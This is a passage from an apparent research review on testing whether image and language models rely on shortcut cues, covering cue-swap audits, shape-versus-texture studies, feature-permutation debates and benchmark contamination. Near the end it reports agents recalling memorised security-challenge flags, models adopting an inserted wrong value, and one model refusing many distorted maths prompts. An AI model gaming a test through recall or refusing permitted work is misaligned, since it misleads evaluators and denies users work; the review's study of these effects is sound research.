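Mohammad and Younis repeated the recolouring test on cars, with shortcuts they call strong, medium and weak. After ordinary training, the flip rates were 0.82, 0.30 and 0.05, which is the right order. But the shortcuts differed both in kind and in how often they matched the label in training. The strong one was the colour of all the painted parts (95%), the medium one was the colour of the background (90%) and the weak one was a small watermark in a corner (85%). The result therefore shows that the test can distinguish a heavily used cue from a barely used one, but not that the flip rate rises steadily with the strength of a single cue. The texture experiments of Park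 and colleagues are closer to a test of that, because they varied only how reliably one cue predicted the label.

The watermark is a useful negative case because the networks hardly learned it, even though it predicted the label well. The flip rate stayed near zero.

### How much of the agreement is built in?

Worst-group accuracy and the flip rate both depend on how the model handles the same planted cue, so they are not independent measurements here. A simple calculation shows how closely they are related.

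Suppose a model is right on every test picture in which the hull cue fits the label, and right on a share $w$ of the conflict cases. Half of the test pictures are conflict cases, so the model is right on $(1+w)/2$ of all pictures. Switching the cue in a picture where it fitted the label produces a conflict case, which the model gets wrong with probability $1-w$. Switching the cue in a conflict case that the model got right makes the cue fit, so the answer stays right. The flip rate is therefore

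$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{(1-w)/2}{(1+w)/2} = \frac{1-w}{1+w}$$

Using worst-group accuracy for $w$ gives these predictions:

| Training method | Tinted hull: predicted | Tinted hull: measured | Pasted hull: predicted | Pasted hull: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.7% | 38.9% | 67.1% | 56.3% |
| JTT | 41.8% | 34.3% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| SUBG | 40.8% | 33.5% | 60.8% | 50.4% |
| GroupDRO | 25.0% | 19.6% | 36.0% | 26.9% |
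| DFR | 15.6% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 12.3% |

The predictions are somewhat too high, which is expected because worst-group accuracy measures only the worse of the two conflict groups and also counts errors unrelated to the hull. But the predictions reproduce most of the pattern without using any result from the intervention, so a correlation near −1 is much less surprising than it looks.

The agreement between the measured and predicted rates does show that the swap itself works. If it had left traces of the old hull, or if its seams had often changed the answer by themselves, the measured rates would have been further from the prediction. A tester can also calculate the flip rate without labelling the shortcut in every picture, which worst-group accuracy requires.

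The pasted-hull experiment risks another kind of circularity. The same operation plants the cue and measures it, so a network might respond only to the two hulls it had memorised. To check this, for one pair of hulls, Mohammad and Younis also swapped in a third hull from a type of ship that the networks had never seen. Its flip rate fell from 23% after ordinary training to 12% after DFR, a much smaller drop than the fall from 79% to 8% for the planted hulls. The DFR networks relied little on the planted cue but still changed 12% of their answers, so perhaps half of the original 23% had other causes. The difference is also imprecise, with three seeds and standard deviations of about five points.

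### What the method found on ordinary ships

Mohammad and Younis then audited a classifier that recognises 26 types of ship with 77.6% accuracy, without planting a shortcut. They define a cell's influence as the probability that swapping it changes whether the classifier gives the right type, averaged over all combinations of swaps in the other five cells. Their control swaps the same cell but takes the replacement from a ship of the same type, which should cause similar damage without adding evidence for another type. They subtract the control's influence from the main swap's, and the "hull-share" is the hull's fraction of the total that remains.

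| Part (sum of three cells) | Influence, donor of another type | Influence, donor of the same type | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.486 | 0.321 | 0.165 | 46% |
| Superstructure | 0.587 | 0.397 | 0.190 | 54% |

The 95% interval for the hull-share is 41% to 52%. About two-thirds of the uncorrected influence also appeared in the control, so a tester without the control would have greatly overestimated how much the classifier responds to evidence of a different type.

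In 476 conflict cases, which combined a ship's own superstructure with the hull of another type, the classifier followed the superstructure 73% of the time and the hull 4.8% of the time. In the rest, it chose a third type. So a hull-share of 46% doesn't mean that the hull decides 46% of the answers. The hull apparently serves mostly as supporting evidence. Some ships have distinctive hulls, so using them may be reasonable, and Mohammad and Younis leave open whether the hull is a shortcut in this task.

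The planted experiments don't validate the hull-share of 46%, because they tested the uncorrected flip rate after a switch between known cues, and the hull-share is a ratio of corrected influences. The evidence for the hull-share is mainly its stability. Replacing the automatic boundary between hull and superstructure with one drawn by a person changed it by only −0.01 (interval −0.04 to 0.02). Moving the boundary by three pixels had a larger effect, −0.05 in one direction and +0.10 in the other. A stable measure could still be consistently wrong, and no experiment compares the hull-share with a known true value.

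This matters because none of the paper's six alternative training methods reduced the hull-share. Five changed it by 0.002 to 0.022, too little to distinguish from chance, and the sixth, which replaced the background, raised it by 0.069. The audit could reliably detect changes of about 0.04. Mohammad and Younis attribute the difference from the planted experiments to group labels, which let a method target the shortcut.

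Their own results make this explanation doubtful. SUBG used group labels in the planted experiments and barely helped. Hull randomisation, one of the six methods, needs no group labels and targets the hull directly by giving each training ship a 50% chance of receiving another ship's hull. In simulations, Alavi found that models keep some reliance on a shortcut when only half of the training inputs are edited, which may explain why the hull-share didn't fall far. One would still expect some reduction. Either the training had little effect on the networks, or the hull-share isn't sensitive enough to show the effect. Auditing a network trained entirely on ships with random hulls would help tell which.

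### Showing a model one cue at a time

A tester can also delete everything except one cue and test the model on what remains. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, where the task was to recognise ten kinds of clothing in pictures pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They planted a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture, and each cue matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures.

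After training, they tested each model on foreground-only pictures, which show the clothing on a plain background, and on shortcut-only pictures, which show just the patch, background or tint. They summarise the two accuracies as a foreground preference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

With standard training, a ResNet-18's scores matched the planted design. Networks trained with patches did better on the patch alone than on the clothing alone at every strength of the planted correlation. Networks trained with backgrounds or tints did better on the clothing at the lowest strength but had come to favour the shortcut by the highest. Accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts also fell as the planted correlation rose, most sharply for patches and tints.

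Dembinsky and colleagues had more trouble reducing the reliance on colour. Their most effective remedy, adding training pictures with everything but the clothing masked, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The gains were clearest for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. They were weaker and less regular for tints, because the mask removes a patch in the corner but can't remove a tint from the clothing itself. This could also affect the test, since a model that relies on colour can get a foreground-only picture right if the clothing keeps its tint.

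Other remedies trained the model to concentrate its attribution map on the clothing. They increased the share of the map inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Without a planted shortcut to test against, a developer might easily have taken the improved maps as evidence that the model itself was better.

Testing cues separately shows whether the model can answer from each cue alone, but not which one it follows when they disagree. Suppose two models add up points for each class and choose the class with the most. Model A gives 3 points to the class that the clothing indicates and 2 to the class that the patch indicates, and model B does the reverse. Both models can answer from either cue alone, but when the cues disagree, model A follows the clothing and model B follows the patch.

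| Model | Clothing only | Patch only | $\Phi$ | In conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 | Always follows the clothing |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0 | Always follows the patch |

Changing the patch while leaving the clothing in place would separate these models immediately, since only B's label would change.

### From planted cues to natural ones

In all these experiments, the testers knew what the shortcut was and how to change it. An auditor of a natural model may not know either. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes Adebayo and colleagues' pessimism about unknown shortcuts, reporting that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model uses a shortcut, even if nobody has specified it. But the method measures this by comparing a model trained on data containing the shortcut to one trained on clean data, and an auditor of a single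 finished model usually has no such pair.

A planted cue may also be easier for the test to detect than a natural one would be. *Which Modality Decides?* looks for predictions with an unusual pattern of reliance, and it planted its shortcuts in only 2% of one dataset and 6% of another. It also kept only the shortcut cases in which the model followed the cue despite contrary evidence. The paper acknowledges that common shortcuts may go undetected. The background in Waterbirds, for instance, matches the label in 95% of the training pictures, so relying on it would be the normal pattern.

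Redundant cues are a problem here too, because a test can be right about each shortcut and still miss their joint effect. Alavi shows that in a linear model, two shortcuts can together outweigh the intended cue even though changing either one alone never flips the predicted label, and reports the same problem in networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts.

Results for one shortcut may not carry over to another, either. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of various training methods across datasets. The results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image collection. The paper compared training methods rather than audits, but its findings are a good reason to validate an audit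 on more than one kind of cue.

Planting can also leave unusually obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found clear signs of the fine-tuning's purpose in the internal activations of 33 language models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. It warns that these signs are probably much stronger than those left by ordinary, more varied training, and recommends mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking for such traces by testing whether a classifier can distinguish the altered model's written reasoning from the original's, and whether the planted purpose is easy to read from the activations.

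## When does the intervention itself mislead?

Interventions on frozen models can lead to contradictory conclusions. Two research groups tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture and disagreed about the same type of network. They had made different edits and measured different things.

### Shape or texture?

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made conflict cases, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 pictures from 16 categories. They then counted how often four convolutional networks and ten people chose the category that matched the shape and how often the one that matched the texture.

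| Classifier | Followed shape | Followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, which were common for both people and networks.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time instead. They smoothed away fine texture with a bilateral filter, which largely preserves strong edges. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outlines of an object's parts. They removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy after each edit as a percentage of accuracy on the original 800 photographs.

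| Classifier | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, though modern training reduces this reliance. In their tests, networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, and those trained on medical pictures more on colour.

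### Preferring a cue and needing it

A conflict case shows which cue a model follows when two cues disagree, while suppressing a cue shows how much accuracy the model loses when the remaining cues still support the right answer. A model can follow texture in every conflict case and still make no errors when ordinary pictures lose their texture, because shape still indicates the right class.

This difference doesn't fully explain the results for ResNet-50, which followed texture in conflict cases but lost more accuracy when its pictures lost their shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest another reason. Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, with the texture, whereas an ordinary photograph of an elephant has elephant skin only on the elephant.

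Suppose a model adds up points for each class. Shape is worth 3 points and texture on the object is worth 2, while the rest of the picture always gives 2.5 points to some unrelated class. If texture also fills the background, it is worth 4 points.

| Picture | Points for shape's class | Points for texture's class | Points for unrelated class | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 5 (same class) | 5 (same class) | 2.5 | Right |
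| Texture removed | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | Right |
| Shape removed | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | Wrong |
| Conflict, texture on object only | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Follows shape |
| Conflict, texture everywhere | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | Follows texture |

This model would look biased towards texture in one experiment and dependent on shape in the other. So both results could be right about ResNet-50, but images whose shape and texture conflict may exaggerate how much texture matters in ordinary photographs.

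The comparison with people is also problematic because Geirhos and colleagues had them answer by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead.

### Edits that change more than the named cue

The "texture" in the conflict cases could include shape as well. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used a picture of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, so a network that chose "bottle" might have recognised the outlines of small bottles. Burgert and colleagues add that the textures also carried colour.

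Suppression has the same difficulty. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after various edits. Their texture measure combines local contrast and fine detail, and their shape measure compares the edited picture's edges with the original's.

| Edit | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Median filter | 36% | 51% |
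| Box blur | 19% | 36% |
| 6-by-6 shuffle | 100% | 18% |

Using a box blur to remove texture also removes almost two-thirds of the shape. The bilateral filter is more selective, but it leaves about half of the texture. The main comparison is therefore between removing about half of the texture and removing four-fifths of another cue.

A rough correction divides each loss of accuracy by the share of the cue that the edit removed. For the ResNet-50 with basic training, the result is about 0.43 for texture (20.5/48) and 0.88 for local shape (72.4/82). Shape still appears more important, but the correction assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the amount removed. Removing the first half of the texture might barely affect accuracy, while removing the rest might make the network fail.

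### Inputs unlike anything in training

An edited picture may also confuse a model just because it is strange. Geirhos and colleagues noticed this when they tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but the networks had trained on photographs, so the result could reflect unfamiliarity with drawings as much as a need for texture. This was one reason the researchers made the conflict cases.

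Shuffling tiles creates straight seams that ordinary photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these seams might affect a model separately from the loss of shape, and that some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways. The ResNet-50 with modern training may therefore have been less affected by the 6-by-6 shuffle because it relied less on local shape, or because it had been trained on similarly altered pictures. A control that added similar seams without moving the tiles would help separate these explanations.

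A mask that hides one cue can introduce another. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate grey rectangles with televisions. Covering the source tag on a horse picture with a grey rectangle could raise the score for "television" and lower the probability of "horse", even if the classifier never used the tag. Placing the same rectangle elsewhere in the picture as a control would reveal this if it had the same effect there. But a rectangle in the middle of the picture might resemble a television more than one in the corner, and the control would then give the wrong correction.

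Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use simulations to show how strange inputs can make a model appear to rely on a feature. They study permutation, in which a tester shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the error rises. In their example, a model receives a person's sex and pregnancy status, so shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men.

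Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the correct output was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no effect. The two features had a correlation of 0.9, so the training data contained almost no examples with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, or the reverse. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees that divide the data at thresholds. Where there were plenty of data, the forest's output depended almost entirely on $x_1$. In the nearly empty regions, some trees based their predictions on examples with a similar $x_1$ and others on examples with a similar $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moved many examples into these regions, which made $x_2$ look important.

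A larger simulation had ten features with known effects. When two of them had a correlation of 0.9, permutation ranked both above three other features with the same effect, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. This happened with random forests and neural networks, but not with linear regression, which extrapolated correctly because the true relationship was linear.

The random forest in the first simulation responds to $x_2$ in the empty regions, so the permutation test correctly describes its behaviour there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that $x_2$ matters for ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about whether a test should use such regions.

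### Should a test break natural correlations?

The dispute developed around Shapley values, a method for dividing credit for a model's output among its features. The method reveals an input's features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. Calculating the expected output while some features are hidden requires choosing values for them. These can be values that normally accompany the known features, or values drawn from the data without regard to the known features, which breaks the correlations between the two.

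*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for breaking correlations between features. In its example, two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average.

If the method preserves the correlation, revealing $x_2$ also reveals $x_1$, and the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Each feature is revealed first in half of the orders, so each receives a credit of 0.25. If the method breaks the correlation, revealing $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output, and $x_1$ receives the full 0.5. Janzing and colleagues prefer the second answer because the model doesn't use $x_2$. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into the model. A tester can set those numbers independently even if the features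 always occur together in the world.

This example is the C-copier and S-copier case with perfect correlation. A model that outputs $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$ would receive the same credits, 0.25 and 0.25, under the method that preserves the correlation, so that method doesn't reveal which of two perfectly correlated cues a model uses.

By contrast, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, object that shuffling features without restriction can produce impossible people, such as retired children, and that a model's outputs for them make explanations unreliable. They propose three alternatives. The first predicts a feature from the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction doesn't explain, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the original range. The second generates artificial copies of the features,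 called knockoffs, that preserve their correlations. The third moves each value only between the ends of a narrow interval around it.

Under certain assumptions about how the features are related, Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the first method creates data with the same distribution as the original. Preserving the distribution makes the method a poor test for a strong shortcut. In Janzing and colleagues' example, $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ perfectly, so the method cannot change $x_1$ and would find no response to it, even though $x_1$ is the only feature the model uses.

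Small changes to a continuous feature within an interval can reveal that a model relies on it, even when the feature is strongly correlated with another. But they can't test categorical changes, such as replacing a lake with a forest, and they may miss reliance in a model that responds only when a feature crosses a distant threshold.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether to break correlations between features depends on the question. Their first example is a model that predicts whether people will default on loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the highest-ranked ones to their averages. Predicted risk fell much further when the Shapley values broke correlations than when they preserved them. This result was almost guaranteed, because for this model the Shapley value that breaks correlations equals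 the change in the raw score when the feature is set to its average.

Their second example aimed to learn about biology. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random, simulated a drug response that depended on those 40, and then trained a model that uses only a few features. Rankings that preserved correlations found more of the 40 genes, because they credited relevant genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones.

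A test for shortcut reliance measures what a particular model does, so it must be able to break the correlation between the shortcut and the intended cue. That correlation may also fail when people use the model. A classifier's response to a picture of a mallard in a forest matters because mallards can stand in forests, but its response to a pregnant man doesn't matter if no such person will ever appear in its input. The tester should therefore consider whether the edited input could occur in use before interpreting the response.

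### When removing one cue shows too little

Preserving correlations also makes redundant cues look unimportant. Suppose a model outputs $x_1 + x_2$, which is exactly right, and the two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The formulas in Hooker and Mentch give these increases in mean squared error, assuming that $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ linearly:

| Test | Increase in error |
|---|---|
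| Shuffle $x_1$ freely | 2.00 |
| Replace $x_1$ with a random value typical for its $x_2$ | 0.38 |
| Train a new model without $x_1$ | 0.19 |
| Train a new model without either feature | 3.80 |

$x_2$ explains 81% of the variance of $x_1$, so a new model without $x_1$ loses only the remaining 19%. The same is true if $x_2$ is removed instead. Removing both features does ten times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features together as well as separately.

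Burgert and colleagues removed visual cues two at a time. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour. These results support their emphasis on shape, but they depend on the same imperfect edits.

### Removing a cue inside the network

*Inference Dynamics* reports that image classifiers keep using a cue after it is removed inside the network. Because the removal is internal, this result does not show that editing the input misses part of a model's reliance on a cue.

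The method starts with two versions of a picture, such as the same bird on a lake and in a forest. It runs the network on both and stores the internal activations at each layer. It then runs the lake picture again up to a chosen layer, replaces the activations at the background's location with those from the forest picture, and lets the network finish. If $z$ is the score for the originally predicted class, the share of the cue's effect removed at layer $l$ is

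$$W_l = \frac{z_{\text{lake}} - z_l}{z_{\text{lake}} - z_{\text{forest}}}$$

where $z_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 6 with the lake and 4 with the forest. If an early replacement lowers it from 6 to 4.2, then $W_l = 0.9$. If a late replacement lowers it only to 5.8, then $W_l = 0.1$.

In the study, "lock-in" means that $W_l$ falls to 0.2 or less and stays there for at least three consecutive tested layers. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this happened in 86% to 93% of cases where the cue had a clear effect. It typically began about three-fifths of the way through the network. By then, information about the background had spread to locations the replacement didn't cover, including the bird's.

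Some lock-in is unavoidable in ViT-B/16, one of the two networks. Its standard form calculates the label from a separate "class token" that gathers information from the whole picture. The method never replaces this token, so replacing other activations after the last layer can't affect the output. How early the effect becomes hard to remove is more informative.

Replacing the background in the picture itself gives $W_l = 1$ by definition, because the formula uses that change as its standard. The study therefore can't show that input-level tests miss anything. It does show that a model may still rely on a cue even when editing only the cue's original location in a late layer has little effect. Editing the input avoids this problem because the cue has not yet spread to other locations.

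### Several operators, realistic edits and sham edits

If two different operators give similar results, those results are less likely to be due to the peculiarities of either one. *Inference Dynamics* replaced backgrounds in two ways, with one of the opposite type and with one chosen regardless of type. Across 2,312 pictures, the depths at which lock-in began had a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two operators. The depths typically differed by 11% of the network's depth, so the ordering of the pictures was more reliable than the exact depth for any one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence when both operators share a fault, such as visible pasted edges. Disagreement can matter too, as with the drug-binding models, one of which appeared to favour the pocket only under substitution.

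Realistic edits make pictures less strange, but they need checking. For a set of computer-generated dog pictures without ready-made outlines, *Inference Dynamics* used two segmentation models to find the dog and kept only pictures on which they agreed closely. To make a new background, it used an image generator to erase the dog from another picture in the set, and it rejected results in which a detector still found an animal. People also inspected 100 edited pictures from each procedure, and the researchers revised any procedure that failed in more than 5% of them. These checks can find obvious damage but may miss faint traces that people don't notice but that affect a network.

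A sham edit follows the whole editing procedure but leaves the cue's value unchanged. In Waterbirds, for example, a tester can replace one lake with another. If this changes the output as much as replacing the lake with a forest does, the forest edit doesn't show that the model relies on the type of background. The ship experiment used same-type donors for this purpose. In *Inference Dynamics*, sham edits did not reproduce the change from early control to late lock-in.

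Sham edits are especially useful for large cues, because a background that fills more than half of the picture leaves no room for a separate control region of equal size. *Inference Dynamics* omits such pictures from its comparison with control regions. But sham edits don't control for how unusual the edited picture is. A gull on a second lake is still typical, while a gull in a forest is not, so some of the remaining difference could be a response to the unusual combination.

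### Retraining after removal

Hooker and Mentch favour removing or shuffling a feature and then training a new model. This avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, but it no longer tests the original model.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. The new network classified by shape in 81% of conflict cases, compared with 22% for the original. This is good evidence that the preference for texture came from the training data rather than the network's design. But the experiment didn't measure how much the original ResNet-50 relied on texture in ordinary photographs.

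Hooker and Mentch found a similar difference when they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values and tested a random forest they had already trained, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Shuffling may have exaggerated temperature's importance by creating unrealistic combinations of weather and season. Alternatively, the original forest may have relied heavily on temperature, while the new one learned to use other features instead.

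## How do the tests carry over to language models?

Testers can also edit the input to a frozen language model and compare its answers, but the results are harder to interpret than with photographs or proteins. Changing one property of a text, such as its length, usually changes others. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so a frozen model can give different answers to the same prompt. Testers therefore need to run the unedited prompt more than once to measure how often the answer changes without an edit.

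Another difficulty is that outsiders seldom know what data a language model was trained on, and that data may include the test questions and their answers.

Conflict cases work much as they do with pictures when testers control the training data. Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model to tell Spanish code from English prose. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code then shows which feature it uses to classify text. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, uses the language. Repeating this test with pairs drawn from 37 features gives each feature a strength, much like a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model will favor and by how much. For pairs left out of the calculation, the predicted feature was correct 92% of the time after fine-tuning. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy (going along with a user's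 mistake) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn some other feature that accompanies the lies in its training data.

### What "held-out" can still mean

For a general-purpose language model, outsiders can't draw new examples from the training distribution or confirm that a question was absent from the training data. The nearest substitute for a held-out test set is a set of questions that people wrote after training ended or kept private. High accuracy on these shows that the model hasn't just memorised the answers, but the same shortcut may work on both the new questions and the old ones.

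Making new questions out of old ones gives a weaker guarantee. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) put fresh names and numbers into 100 templates based on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy changed by −4.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5, −0.7 for Llama 3.1 and −1.8 for Gemma 3. The paper is mainly about detecting wrong answers, and it warns that this comparison could miss a small effect of familiarity. Generating more versions of each template wouldn't help much, because the precision depends on the number of templates. Even the altered problems may resemble training data, since they keep the structure of GSM8K problems.

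Testers can sometimes observe memorisation directly. *Reveree* (2026) studies AI agents on security challenges in which they analyse a program to find a hidden string, called a flag. Given only the challenge descriptions, agents could recall flags from picoCTF, a public collection of such challenges.

### Altered problems

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) convert each GSM8K problem into a short program, change the program and run it to get the new correct answer. Their simplest alteration replaces only the numbers. Most models were about 95% accurate on the original problems, and nearly all lost around 10 points on the altered ones. In a manual check, 3.3% of the altered problems were invalid, which could explain at most about a third of the drop.

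Other alterations add a condition or assumption, which also adds a step to the solution. To control for this, Xu and colleagues compared problems with the same number of steps, and the models still did worse on the altered ones. However, the number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty, since random numbers can make the arithmetic in each step harder. Most models also improved when the prompt included worked examples of both original and altered problems, so some of the errors probably came from unfamiliarity with the new format.

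Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tried to control difficulty more thoroughly in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. They altered 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in two ways. Renaming changes only the names of the variables, for example to misleading words or random letters. Rewriting changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof, so a problem about a buoy with two cones might become one about a buoy with a single cone.

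A rewritten problem can be harder than the original. Hao and colleagues had a language model compare the two versions of each problem without knowing which was the original. It judged 487 rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 equally difficult. Separately, they selected 333 rewrites whose statements and solutions were similar in length to the originals. These are the average drops in accuracy for 18 models:

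| Problems compared | Number | Drop after rewriting | Drop after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,051 | 10.0 points | 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| Similar length | 333 | 5.6 | At most 3.1 |
| Judged equally difficult | 537 | 3.4 | 0.2 to 2.0 |

Greater difficulty thus seems to explain much of the drop after rewriting. Hao and colleagues emphasise that models have trouble applying a proof plan in a new setting. The controlled comparisons support this, but the effect is much smaller than the headline figure. The 18 models, which include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old now. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 56.6% to 32.9% on 76 rewritten problems, though this comparison doesn't control for difficulty.

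Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to memorisation or reasoning, such as refusals. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the mathematics of competition problems unchanged but distorted the text, for example by reversing the letters of every word, and told the models how to decode it. Some open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would make Claude look bad at mathematics when it had not attempted those problems.

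A small drop does not rule out memorisation either, because an agent that has memorised a flag may still recognise the renamed challenge. In *Reveree*, renaming or paraphrasing lowered success on previously solved picoCTF challenges by at most about 5 points. The drops were 8 to 30 points on NYU-CTF, where agents showed little sign of recalling flags.

### Looking for the old answer

Altered problems are more informative when memorisation predicts a particular wrong answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses pairs of edits. One changes a number in the question, so the old answer should no longer be right, and the other only paraphrases the question. A model that recites a memorised answer would give it both times, while one that solves the problem would change its answer only when the number changes.

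*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swaps a problem's answer with one of its given numbers. For example, if the original problem is to find the total number of apples in three bags of four, the reversed problem gives the total of 12 and the task is to find how many apples are in each bag. Across 20 models, 2.9% of answers to reversed problems from MATH-500, an older benchmark, matched the original answer, compared with 0.4% for AIME 2025, a more recent competition. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, then reasoned that the number couldn't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem.

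Zhao and colleagues consider this evidence of memorisation suggestive but not conclusive. The reversed problem states the original answer, so a model might copy the number from the text rather than recall it. Some matches may also be coincidences, which are more likely in benchmarks where most answers are small whole numbers.

Their overall accuracy figures are even harder to interpret, because reversing a problem can make it easier. On AIME 2025, Gemma 3 12B was right 14.3% of the time on the originals and 46.4% on the reversed versions.

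### Inserted hints

A tester can also supply the predicted wrong answer. In a hint test, the tester adds a suggested answer to a question and counts how often the model changes its answer to match. The suggestion should be wrong, because a model that gives the correct answer after a correct suggestion may have reached it without the suggestion.

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The tester then asks each question twice more, once unchanged and once with an added sentence that suggests a wrong option the model did not choose the first time.

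| Second question | Answers that changed | Moved to the suggested option | Moved to another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| With the suggestion | 35 | 27 | 8 |

The increase from 15 to 35 changes could mean only that extra text disturbs the model, much as a grey patch can disturb an image classifier. But if the other three options were equally attractive, disturbance alone would move only about 12 of the 35 answers to the suggested one. In fact 27 moved there, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses the suggestion. As a matched control, the tester can change only which wrong option the sentence names. If the answers move to the new option, they are changing because of what the sentence suggests, not just because a sentence was added.

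Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, inserted wrong values into arithmetic problems. A random error would seldom equal the inserted value, so even a few matches are informative. When models were told in the prompt to rely on a "definitive" value, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that value in 12 of 12 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 6 of 6, Kimi K3 in 2 of 6, GLM-5.2 in 0 of 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 0 of 2.

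None of the models followed the wrong value in any of the 14 cases where the prompt presented it as other people's answer, or in any of the 7 cases where the prompt asked the model to check it. These samples are tiny, and Pan and Pan describe them as exploratory. The pattern also looks more like instruction following than reliance on a shortcut.

### Replayed transcripts

Testing an AI agent is harder because an early edit can change the agent's later steps. If an agent reads a different web page, it may run different searches, and the two runs will soon differ in many ways. In *CiteChoice*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) avoid this by replaying recorded transcripts. They had an agent based on GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions using web searches. Then they reconstructed each conversation, made a chosen change and had the model regenerate only the final answer. Software checked that the rest of the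 transcript was identical.

They wanted to know what determines which sources the model cites. They selected 113 pairs of sources. The two sources in each pair came from the same search and appeared to support the same fact, so the model could reasonably cite either. A person later confirmed this for 103 of the pairs. They tested one source in each pair both above and below the other, with its text formatted either as plain prose or as headings and lists. This gave four combinations per pair, or 452 trials in total.

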